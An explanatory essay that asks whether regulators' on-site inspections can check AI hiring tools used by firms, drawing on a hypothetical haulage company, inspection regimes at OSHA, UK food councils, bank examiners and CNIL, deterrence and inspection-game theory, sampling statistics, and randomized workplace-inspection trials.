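# Can field inspection by regulators work for AI used inside organizations?

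## What field inspection is and what it must establish about AI in a firm

In a field inspection, public officials visit a firm's premises or examine its live systems to check whether it is meeting its legal duties. Governments use inspections in areas such as workplace safety, food hygiene, banking and data protection. Inspectors observe what people and machines are doing, ask questions, read records, and compare what they find with the law and with what the firm has told the regulator. Organizations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applicants, assess borrowers or direct staff, and their legal duties still apply when they do. It is much less settled for AI than for kitchens and factory floors whether inspectors can find out what a firm really does, and whether the prospect of a visit would keep firms within the law.

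### How a visit differs from other checks

The nearest alternative to field inspection is desk review, in which officials work from documents or data that the firm sends them, without visiting. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, does both. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists 323 checks for the year: 165 on site, 126 online, 27 on documents and 5 by hearing. For a check on documents, the firm fills in a questionnaire and attaches supporting papers. For a check on site, a delegation investigates at the firm's premises. Hearings and online checks fall between the two. At a hearing, the firm's representatives answer questions at CNIL's offices and may have to give officials access to the firm's computer systems. In an online check, officials mostly look at what anyone can reach on the web, sometimes under an assumed identity. This works well for checking a website's cookie banner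 but would reveal little about a tool that only the personnel department can log in to.

When a complaint is less serious and the complainant agrees, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) telephones the employer, faxes the details and expects a written answer within five working days. If the answer is adequate and the complainant is satisfied, OSHA generally does not visit the workplace. This process relies heavily on the complainant, who can often see whether the employer's reply is true. A job applicant rejected by software can't see inside the firm to check its reply.

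A private audit can involve the same interviews and samples as an inspection, but the firm normally chooses and pays the auditor and agrees the scope, and the auditor cannot issue a penalty. Bank examiners use such audits in their own work. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, try where they can to test the work of a bank's auditors instead of repeating it, according to the agency's manual, *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025).

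Approval before sale comes earlier than field inspection and covers the product, not its user. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI rules have inherited the approach of product regulation, which imposes duties when something enters the market and assumes that the risks come from outside use. They write about companies that build the most advanced models and use them in-house, so only part of their argument carries over to an ordinary employer. That part carries over because even when a tool arrives in good order, the employer then decides what to use it for, how to set it up and how much to trust it.

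### An ordinary visit in three trades

OSHA has jurisdiction over about 7 million worksites and has to choose which to inspect. It puts imminent danger first, followed by deaths, which employers must report within 8 hours, and severe injuries, which they must report within 24. Worker complaints are next, then referrals from other agencies or the media, then industries and workplaces with high injury rates, and then checks on whether earlier offenders have fixed the violations. The inspector normally gives no notice, although the employer may insist on a warrant. Before the visit, the inspector reads the site's inspection history, works out which standards are likely to apply and packs measuring instruments.

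The visit opens with a short meeting where the inspector explains why OSHA picked the site and what the inspection will cover. A manager then accompanies the inspector around the workplace, along with an employees' representative if there is one. The inspector looks for hazards, reads the injury records and talks to a number of employees in private. A violation that the employer corrects on the spot still leads to a citation. After a closing meeting, OSHA may issue citations, with proposed fines and deadlines for fixing the violations, within six months of the violation. The employer then has 15 working days to contest them before an independent commission.

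Labour inspectors elsewhere may have less freedom. *Current and future roles of enforcement authorities relevant for tackling undeclared work* (Mineva, Stefanov and Dixon, 2024), a paper for the European Labour Authority, lists requirements for prior notice, limits on how often and how long inspectors may visit, and a frequent lack of authority to enter private homes. That last limit matters more as people work remotely. The paper also reports that inspectorates that choose visits by risk find more violations than those that follow a fixed timetable, as one would expect when inspectors go where they already suspect violations.

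Local councils inspect food businesses in the United Kingdom. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Food safety inspections and enforcement*, officers may enter at any reasonable time and usually arrive without an appointment. How often they come depends on the type of business and its record. Torbay Council, for instance, leaves six months to three years between visits, depending on the kind of food, past scores, and how many customers there are and how vulnerable they are. According to Cumberland Council's *Food inspections*, officers watch how staff store, cook, reheat and cool food, and read the temperature records. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Food premises inspections* says officers may also question any employee about his or her tasks. Minor failings lead to a letter, and worse ones to a formal notice, seizure of food, closure or prosecution. The government's guide *Food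 safety* says officers will return after a notice.

Banks, by contrast, know roughly when the examiners are coming. US law requires a full on-site examination of every bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run, well-capitalized banks below a size limit. The interim rule in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) raised that limit from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets. An FDIC supervisor calls the bank at least 90 days ahead, and a regional director must approve any visit without notice. Examiners read policies, audit reports and board minutes off site where they can. At the bank they meet managers and do "transaction testing", which means checking individual loans or payments against the rules and the bank's own account of them. They have a right of access to all records and employees. The bank receives a rating from 1 (best)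 to 5, which examiners discuss with senior managers and often with the directors.

This model is moving closer to desk review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, dropped a set of fixed tests for smaller banks from January 2026. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025) allows smaller samples and more reliance on reports supplied by the bank. The consequences of a finding have also changed. Regulators can still order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or, at the extreme, end its deposit insurance. But a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 2 November, directs OCC and FDIC examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Consumer Finance Monitor reads the rule as requiring examiners to tie a finding to such a risk and not simply to a defective procedure. A bank that ignores its own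 written policy on AI might therefore receive only an informal observation, unless the lapse also threatens its finances or breaks a law.

A factory inspector checks the paperwork against the machine, a kitchen inspector against the food, and a bank inspector against individual transactions. An inspector of AI needs an equivalent, and the bank transaction is the closest one.

### Four questions about one hiring tool

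Suppose a haulage company, Tilbrook Freight, has 100 trainee posts to fill and receives 10,000 applications. It buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each applicant's suitability from their written answers and displays the score as red, amber or green. A hiring manager then chooses who goes forward. Tilbrook is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system in its own work. The vendor is the provider, the organization that builds the system or sells it under its own name. The tool keeps a decision log, a record of the system's version, inputs and outputs, and any human action on them. Tilbrook's written policy describes the tool as an aid and requires a manager to review every applicant.

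An inspector who visits Tilbrook has to answer four questions:

1. Is AI in use, and for what?
2. Are the running version and its settings the ones that the firm has declared?
3. Does the human review that the policy describes take place?
4. What results does the system have for people?

*Recruitment rewired*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, provides some evidence of how real employers would fare in an inspection. It draws on material the ICO gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common violations are among employers in general. The findings do indicate what answers an inspector is likely to hear.

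It can be hard to establish even whether a firm uses AI by asking. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many employers did not think automated decisions were taking place, so they would have sincerely answered "no" to an official who asked. Their tools scored CVs and written answers, rated candidates on games and psychometric tests, or evaluated language and tone in video interviews to predict personality. Employers used these tools for some posts and not for others. They also used yes-or-no filters, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country, which the ICO does not count as decisions because they only enforce a fixed rule. At Tilbrook, the inspector would do better to pick one rejected application and follow it from arrival to refusal, noting each piece of software that processed it.

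To check the version and the settings, the inspector has to compare dates. Suppose Tilbrook's file holds a test report on version 3.1 from January. The vendor released version 3.2 in March, and in May someone in the personnel department raised the score an applicant needs to avoid a red. The report may be accurate and still describe a tool that nobody is using any more. The vendor doesn't control all the settings either, since the recruiter, as the ICO notes, sets the weights that a tool gives to traits such as adaptability. The inspector has to read the version number, the weights and the cut-off on the live system, and then find out what they were on the days when Tilbrook rejected people.

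The ICO found the widest gap between description and practice in human review. The test in British law is whether a person has meaningful involvement in the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* defines this as real influence before the decision takes effect, together with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers believed they met the test and called their tools "decision support", but the evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the green scores, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a thorough human review. Because most employers believed they met the test, a questionnaire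 would not have revealed how they actually reviewed candidates.

At Tilbrook the log could show this. If the tool marked 6,000 applicants red and the manager rejected them all in one three-hour session, the manager spent less than two seconds on each. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and firms buy such tools to save that time. Fines can be large. In August 2026 CNIL announced that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber almost EUR 825 million for automated decisions about individual drivers.

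A firm could pass on all of these points and still treat people badly, so the inspector must also ask about results. Many of the employers in the ICO's study had not fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, though a few reviewed them regularly. The ICO did not examine outcomes itself. If 4,000 women and 6,000 men apply to Tilbrook and the tool marks 480 of the women and 1,200 of the men green, the pass rates are 12% and 20%. The inspector can use such a gap to decide where to investigate, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination. The calculation is simple, but it needs data on applicants' sex, which Tilbrook may never have collected or may keep in another system. The inspector also cannot talk to rejected applicants on the premises, the way OSHA's inspector can talk to the workers beside a machine.

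### Harder than a machine guard, and easier

A machine guard is a cover that keeps hands away from moving parts. An inspector can see whether it is there and measure the gap around it. Anyone walking past can notice if it is missing. If it fails, somebody goes to hospital and the employer has to report the injury.

Tilbrook's tool offers little of this. It may run on the vendor's servers, perhaps in another country, with only the staff and the browser they use to reach it in the office. The vendor can replace the model overnight. Kwon and Casper warn that one-time checks miss systems that change continuously, and they expect the problem to be worst for in-house systems, because no outside customer demands stable versions. The vendor of a bought-in tool does have customers, so it has some reason to number releases and announce changes. Tilbrook has no such reason to record changes to its own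 settings, and a manager can alter them in a minute and restore them before a visit.

AI use can also leave no visible trace. An inspector walking round the building would not see that a manager had pasted CVs into a public chatbot. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Hiring is a partial exception. The ICO found that applicants who took an automated test knew they had taken one, but seldom learned how the tool reached its result or what followed from it. A wrongly rejected applicant gets an email and may never suspect that a score was the reason, so nothing like OSHA's 24-hour injury report prompts an inspection.

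A decision log can make AI easier to inspect, because software can record every decision as it happens, with the time, the version and the score. An inspector can then examine all 10,000 applications instead of only what happens during the visit. By contrast, nobody can establish whether a machine guard was in place last March unless someone wrote it down. A kitchen's temperature sheet also records past conditions, but a cook can fill it in at the end of the week. An inspector can also experiment on the software, for example by submitting the same invented application twice under different names, which is safer than testing a machine guard by hand.

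All this holds only if someone switched logging on, kept the records and can produce them. Whether the law obliges a firm or its vendor to hand them over is a separate question. Even a complete log can't establish that a manager read an application. It can show that the manager opened it at 14:02 and rejected it at 14:04, but a manager who knows the time is being recorded can leave the page open without reading it.

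A firm can send its log by secure transfer, so regulators could do much of the analysis in their own offices. The reason to go in person is that the firm otherwise decides what to send. An official at the manager's screen can export the log directly from the live system, check that it includes recent decisions, ask the manager to work through the next twenty applicants, and then ask a colleague in private whether the manager usually works that way.

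## Theory: how many visits deter, and how many records are enough

Most firms will not see an inspector in any given year. Whether they still obey the law depends on what they think they would lose from a visit, which depends partly on how much an inspector can learn from a limited number of records. Economists and statisticians have fairly simple formulas for both.

### When a violation pays

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which people offend when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. An offence brings in an amount Y and leads, with probability p, to a conviction that costs the offender f. The expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For a firm that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk,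 this simplifies to Y − pf, so the offence pays if Y is larger than pf.

With inspections, p has two parts. One is the inspection rate, the share of firms that get a visit in a year. The other is the detection rate, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. The firm complies if

inspection rate × detection rate × fine > gain from violating.

Suppose Tilbrook runs two hiring rounds a year, and in each round saves 200 hours of a manager's time, at €50 an hour, by not reading the applications that the tool scores red. It gains €20,000 a year. If there are 10,000 such firms, and inspectors make 500 visits a year and find half of the violations at the firms they visit, a violating firm has a 5% × 50% = 2.5% chance of being caught each year. To deter it, the fine must exceed €20,000 / 0.025 = €800,000. A firm that violated every year would go 40 years on average before an inspector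 caught it, and would save €800,000 in that time.

A haulage company may not have €800,000, and threatening to fine a firm more than it owns adds no deterrence. Becker also mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very heavy. A law can reach the same total with small fines if it counts each applicant as a separate violation, since €800,000 spread over the 12,000 red-scored applicants in two rounds is about €67 each. Under a law with fines of hundreds of dollars per violation, such as New York City's law on hiring tools, the total therefore depends heavily on how officials count violations.

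The condition is crude. "Fine" has to stand for everything the firm would lose, including legal fees, customers and the use of the tool, and some firms comply because they think they should. But it does show how much the quality of a visit matters:

| Detection rate | Fine needed with 500 visits | Visits needed with a fine of €800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €4,000,000 | 2,500 |
| 25% | €1,600,000 | 1,000 |
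| 50% | €800,000 | 500 |
| 80% | €500,000 | 313 |

Raising the detection rate from 25% to 50% deters as much as doubling the number of visits. A regulator could therefore spend up to twice as much on each visit to achieve that increase, for instance by sending someone who can query a database, and be no worse off. An inspector who only reads Tilbrook's policy and asks whether managers follow it probably has one of the lowest detection rates in the table, given how many employers in the ICO's study sincerely believed that their human review was adequate.

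Becker's model also implies that, because visits cost public money and fines don't, the cheapest policy when offenders are indifferent to risk is to cut the chance of punishment almost to zero and raise the fine to match. This policy works even better if they dislike risk. A higher chance of punishment deters more than a proportionate rise in the fine only if offenders like risk. Becker read early statistics on serious crime in the United States as showing this pattern. Company managers differ from those offenders, but a manager who skips the reviews may also act as if they like risk, because the saving appears in this year's budget and the fine would fall on the firm, perhaps after the manager has moved on. That is a reason to prefer more frequent detection to a very large fine that is almost never paid.

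All of this concerns general deterrence, the effect of the threat on firms that nobody has visited. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it, and with so few visits it works slowly on its own. Suppose all 10,000 firms are violating, and inspectors visit 500 at random each year and catch half of the violators they visit. If each firm they catch reforms for good and the others don't change, 250 firms reform in the first year, and about 78% are still violating after ten years. The regulator therefore needs other firms to hear about its visits. Those firms respond to the inspection and detection rates they believe in. These can be higher than the true rates if the regulator publicizes its findings, or lower if the first firms visited tell their competitors that the inspector never opened the software.

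### When the regulator reacts too

Becker's condition holds the inspection rate fixed. But a regulator may also respond to what firms do, because if nearly all comply, visits start to look like a waste of money. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

Take one firm and one regulator, who choose at the same time. A visit costs the regulator €5,000. A violation does €100,000 of harm to applicants, unless a visit finds it, in which case the regulator prevents the harm. The detection rate is 50%, and the firm's gain and fine are €20,000 and €800,000 as before. The fine goes to the treasury, so the regulator doesn't count it as income. The average payoffs, in thousands of euros, are:

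| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator visits** | firm 0, regulator −5 | firm −380, regulator −55 |
| **Regulator stays away** | firm 0, regulator 0 | firm +20, regulator −100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the firm always complies, the regulator does better by not visiting. But if the regulator never visits, the firm does better by violating, which makes visits worthwhile again. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. This requires the regulator to visit at random, at a rate that leaves the firm indifferent between complying and violating, and the firm to violate at random, at a rate that leaves the regulator indifferent between visiting and staying away.

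Call the inspection rate q. The firm gets 0 from complying and −380q + 20(1 − q) from violating. These are equal when q is 5%. Call the violation rate v. The regulator gets −5(1 − v) − 55v from visiting and −100v from staying away, and these are equal when v is 10%. In general terms:

- inspection rate = gain from violating / (detection rate × fine)
- violation rate = cost of a visit / (detection rate × harm)

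The fine does not appear in the second line, so if a legislature doubles it to €1.6 million, the regulator halves its visits to 2.5% and one firm in ten still violates. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, concluded that, in general, changing one player's payoffs in a game like this changes the other player's behaviour. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the police, like rain, as a hazard with a fixed probability. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) recommends changing the enforcers' payoffs instead. In the example, halving the cost of a visit would cut violations from 10% to 5%, and raising the detection rate to 80% would cut them to 6.25%. So even if Tsebelis is right about fines, good decision logs would still help, because they make visits cheaper and more likely to detect violations.

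Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs in Tsebelis's game using findings from empirical studies and concluded that the severity of fines may affect offending after all. A more basic objection is that Tsebelis's result assumes a regulator who decides afresh each time whether a visit is worth making. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, builds on work by Michael Maschler from 1966 and proves that the outcome changes if the inspector can commit to a rate in advance. At a rate of 5% the firm is indifferent between complying and violating, and at any higher rate it prefers to comply. By committing to a rate just above 5%, the regulator visits about as often as before, but violations disappear. Its expected loss falls from €10,000 per firm to €250, the cost of the visits.

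The size of the fine matters again if the regulator commits to a number of visits. Suppose it has the staff for 300 visits among 10,000 firms and makes all of them whatever happens. With a fine of €800,000, a firm expects to gain €20,000 from violating and lose €12,000 in fines, so it violates. With a fine of €1.6 million, it expects to lose €24,000, so it complies.

I̶n̶ practice regulators seem closer to this second case than to the first.

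Legislatures set inspection agencies' budgets a year ahead, and US law fixes how often examiners must visit a bank. Both commit inspectors in advance. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that the commitment need not be formal, because a far-sighted inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders does as well as one that can bind itself. But the temptation to inspect less when firms comply, which drives Tsebelis's result, remains. An agency that reports near-perfect compliance for several years gives its funders a reason to cut its staff. Actual compliance would also be incomplete, because firms differ in how much they gain from breaking the rules. An expected penalty of €20,000 deters a firm that would save €19,000 but not one that would save €30,000.

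Committing to a number of visits is also weaker than committing to a rate. In von Stengel's longer version of the game, the firm can count the visits, and once the inspector has none left it violates in every remaining period. If a regulator promises exactly one surprise visit a year, a firm visited in January has eleven free months. If visits always detect violations, and a firm loses as much from being caught as it gains from an undetected violation, the best schedule under von Stengel's formula gives each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of the visit and December a 2 in 13 chance. Even this schedule leaves the firm with plenty of safe time. A regulator can avoid the problem by selecting firms at random again every month, so that a visit in January doesn't rule out another in February.

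### How many clean records are enough

Once inside, the inspector has to decide how much to read. Software can count all 10,000 of Tilbrook's scores, but somebody usually has to read an application to judge whether its rejection was a mistake. Suppose a share p of the decisions is wrong. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The inspector wants this probability to be no more than 5%, so that a clean sample would be a surprise if the error rate were really p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

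n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If an inspector checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, they can rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 clean records. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the log unless it is very short. Gross violations take far fewer records to find. If half of all decisions are wrong, a sample of five has about a 97% chance of including at least one wrong decision.

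Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean records is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claim to have had no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the full formula is more flexible because it works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the two samples grow to 90 and 459. At 95%, a plan that allows for one error needs 93 records instead of 59 to rule out a 5% rate.

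These numbers assume that the inspector recognizes every error in the records checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of drug trials with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and the same question applies to records with no reported errors. If an inspector spots only half of the wrong decisions, 59 clean records rule out an error rate of about 10%, and ruling out 5% takes 119. If the inspector spots only one in ten, ruling out 5% takes 598. It may well be this hard to tell from the log alone whether a manager really read the applications.

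The chance that a firm is fine after a clean inspection depends partly on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that the firm is fine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new X-ray contrast agent, which 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who expects the new one to be similar gets an upper limit of 0.11%. Prior knowledge about firms will often raise the estimated risk instead. Suppose an inspector visits only after a credible complaint, and 80% of such firms have a 5% error rate while the rest have none. After 59 clean records, there is still about a 16% chance that the firm has the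 5% error rate. If only half of such firms had that rate, the chance would be under 5%.

The upper limit is not an estimate, either. An official who finds 59 clean records at Tilbrook and reports "up to 500 wrongful decisions" has found no wrongful decisions. Winkler and colleagues give an example from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A proper estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious choice had understated her chance of being ill. Similarly, a regulator that assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an automated check for falsified logs could dismiss a correct alarm.

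### Telling two groups apart

To find out whether a tool treats two groups differently, an inspector needs far more people than records for an error check. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

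n = 7.85 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two chosen risks. The terms in brackets measure the random variation in each group's result. The formula gives 385, and a slightly stricter version gives 388, so about 390 people per group is a reasonable target. Halving the gap to five percentage points quadruples the requirement to about 1,560.

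Tilbrook, with 4,000 women and 6,000 men, passes this test easily. At a firm with 100 applicants of each sex, an inspector could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. If one applicant in 20 belongs to an ethnic minority, the inspector needs records for around 4,000 applicants in total to detect a ten-point gap. Most small employers will never have that many. A finding of "no significant difference" at such a firm means very little, and an inspector would learn more by combining data from several firms that use the same tool.

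### Versions, subgroups and shared vendors

A plain random sample can miss the part of the log where the errors are. Suppose 200 of Tilbrook's 10,000 applicants have foreign qualifications that the tool misreads. A random sample of 59 records would include about one of them on average, and none 30% of the time. Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the log into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. The inspector might take 60 red, 60 amber and 60 green applications. If six of the reds are wrong and none of the others, the estimated error rate for the whole log is 6%, because reds make up 60% of the log and 10% of the sampled reds are wrong. Simply dividing 6 by 180 would give 3.3%, which is too low because reds are only a third of the sample.

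Software versions should be strata too. Fifty-nine clean records from February are no evidence about June, because Tilbrook's March update and new May cut-off came in between. To rule out a 5% error rate in each of the three periods, the inspector needs 59 records from each, or 177 in all. For the same reason, the sample should include records from before the firm knew a visit was coming.

Firms that buy from the same vendor are also likely to share errors. If the vendor's model misreads foreign qualifications at Tilbrook, it probably misreads them at the vendor's other customers too. Statisticians allow for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of firms in each cluster and r is the correlation between firms in the same cluster. Suppose a regulator inspects 500 firms, 100 for each of five vendors, and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 20.8,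 so the 500 firms provide about as much information on how common errors are in the industry as 24 firms with unrelated tools would.

The same correlation helps enforcement. If a vendor has 200 customers, and inspectors visit 5% of firms each year and find half of the violations there, the chance that they catch a given flaw at one or more customers within a year is over 99%. The regulator can then write to the other 199. The calculation assumes that each visit is an independent chance to notice the flaw. If the flaw is hard to see at one customer because of how the software works, it will be equally hard to see at the rest. The calculation also covers only flaws in what the vendor supplies. If Tilbrook's personnel department raised a cut-off, or a manager there doesn't read the reds, inspectors can find that only at Tilbrook.

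### Whom to visit

Targeting means choosing firms by expected risk or expected benefit instead of at random. The case for it follows from Becker's condition. Suppose 1,000 large employers would each save €100,000 by breaking the rules, and 9,000 small ones would each save €10,000. An inspection detects a violation 50% of the time, and the fine is €800,000 for every firm. Inspectors must then visit 25% of the large firms and 2.5% of the small ones each year to deter them, which takes 250 plus 225 visits, or 475 in total. Deterring everyone with a single rate would mean visiting 25% of all firms, or 2,500 visits a year.

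Uneven inspection rates can be better even if all firms are alike. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms that each gain €20,000, suppose the fine is only €400,000. Deterring a firm now takes an inspection rate of 10%. If the regulator spreads its 500 visits evenly, the rate is 5% and every firm violates. If it announces that this year it will visit only one region with 5,000 of the firms, the rate there is 10% and those firms comply. The other 5,000 violate either way. Concentrating visits helps when the budget is too small to deter everyone, though a regulator may find it hard to defend in public.

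Targeting goes wrong when firms outside the target group learn that they won't be inspected. In the first example, a regulator that sent all 500 visits to large employers would leave 9,000 small ones with nothing to fear. Targeting also depends on a good guess about where the risk is, and the experiments with randomly assigned inspections can test that guess. For AI, the regulator has little to base a guess on. Complaints are a poor guide when rejected applicants don't know that software scored them. Past inspections show violations only where inspectors looked. And if officials pick firms from a register of firms that declare their AI use, a firm can lower its risk of a visit by not declaring.

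Random visits help remedy this ignorance because they can uncover violations nobody suspected and let the regulator estimate how common violations are. If inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen firms and find violations at ten, the share of all firms where such a visit would find one is probably between 5% and 18%. If inspectors detect violations at only half of the violating firms they visit, the true share of violators is about twice that. The regulator can't make such an estimate from targeted visits unless it knows how likely it was to pick each firm.

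A regulator can combine the two methods by sorting firms into risk classes and choosing firms at random within each class. It would inspect a larger share of firms in the riskier classes, but some in every class. No firm could then be sure of avoiding inspection, and the regulator could weight its findings to represent the whole industry, as with the red, amber and green records. The classes could also account for vendors, so that inspectors see as many different tools as possible before visiting a second customer of the same one.

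## Experiments that assigned inspections at random

Random visits also let researchers measure how a visit affects a firm. Ordinary inspection records aren't enough, because inspectors mostly go where someone has complained or got hurt. Inspected workplaces therefore have more injuries than others, though the inspectors didn't cause them. Injuries also tend to fall after a sudden rise whether or not anyone visits, so a visit at the peak will seem to have reduced them. When a lottery picks the firms, the inspected and uninspected groups differ at the outset only by luck, and researchers can calculate how large a gap luck alone would produce.

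Regulators have randomly assigned inspections of workplace safety, pollution, clinics and home care. None of the trials described here involved AI, but they show some of the conditions under which inspections change what firms do.

### Fewer injuries after a visit

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones, matched by industry, region and size. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for their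 cost.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Levine (2012) explained the choice in testimony to Congress. Inspectors often find that a firm's log is incomplete and order it to keep a better one, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries even if accidents do not increase. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the reported injury rates of very large manufacturers more than doubled.

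The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Estimated employment was 2.7% higher after an inspection and sales 0.2% higher, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study can't rule out a loss large enough for a firm to notice.

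The study was also less of an experiment than its title suggests, because the researchers did not have the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names and had to assemble the comparison group themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor noted in a review that this group may include firms that Cal/OSHA drew but never inspected. The department classed the study as well conducted but nonexperimental, and rated its evidence as moderate.

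From 1999 to 2014 OSHA ran a federal programme that came closer to a true experiment. The programme, Site-Specific Targeting, used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. About 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates went on a first list and the next 7,000 or so on a second. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many names at random from its part of the list. A workplace did not learn that it was on a list until the inspector arrived. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010, which gave them about 7,000 cases where the lottery picked a workplace and 9,000 where it didn't. They estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker away from work for at least a day) over five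 years, a fall of 9%.

That estimate depends on a correction, because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were visited. According to the appendix to the paper by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces by the end of the fourth year after the lottery, but also 28% of the others, often because a later lottery picked them. Simply comparing the chosen workplaces with the others therefore understates the effect of a visit.

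*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the study, gives much smaller figures. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, being selected by the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, and each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures did not adjust for inspections of workplaces that the lottery had not selected. The simplest adjustment would raise 0.8 to about 1.1, and including a fifth year would add a little more. These changes don't explain the whole gap, so the two analyses must also differ in other ways. A cautious reader might treat about one injury prevented per inspection as the better-supported figure.

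The visits look worthwhile even at the lower figure. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and a serious injury costs society about $53,500, according to the appendix. Preventing 0.8 of an injury is therefore worth about $43,000, although employers also had to pay to fix the hazards.

A second federal trial, reported in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to receive a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on injuries or violations. But together with a second, non-randomized comparison, the trial could rule out only a fall in injury rates of more than 40%, so an effect of 3% or 9% would have been far too small to detect.

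### Whom OSHA could have visited instead

OSHA built its lists from past injury rates. That sounds sensible, but a warehouse with 20 injuries a year may be so set in its ways that a visit prevents only one, while a visit to a factory with 12 prevents three. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared OSHA's choices with two alternatives. One sends inspectors to the workplaces likely to have the most injuries in the coming years, and the other to those where a visit is likely to prevent the most. Their method works like this:

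1. Split the workplaces in the lottery at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Build two models from the training half. The first, a "Super Learner", blends several statistical methods to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. The second, a "causal forest", predicts how many an inspection would prevent. It grows many decision trees, each of which sorts workplaces into groups by traits such as size and past injuries, and compares lottery winners with losers inside each group.
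3. Use each model to rank the workplaces it has not seen, and mark those that OSHA would visit if it started at the top and made no more inspections than before.
4. Among the marked workplaces in the test half, compare the injuries that lottery winners and losers really had.

The last step protects the result from a model's mistakes. Suppose a model marks 400 workplaces in the test half, of which 180 had won the lottery and 220 had lost. If the winners then averaged 5.0 serious injuries a year and the losers 5.6, winning prevented an average of about 0.6 injuries a year per workplace, whatever the model had predicted. A model with no skill would mark workplaces where the gap was no larger than average. The researchers repeated this with 250 different splits and took the median, so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky split.

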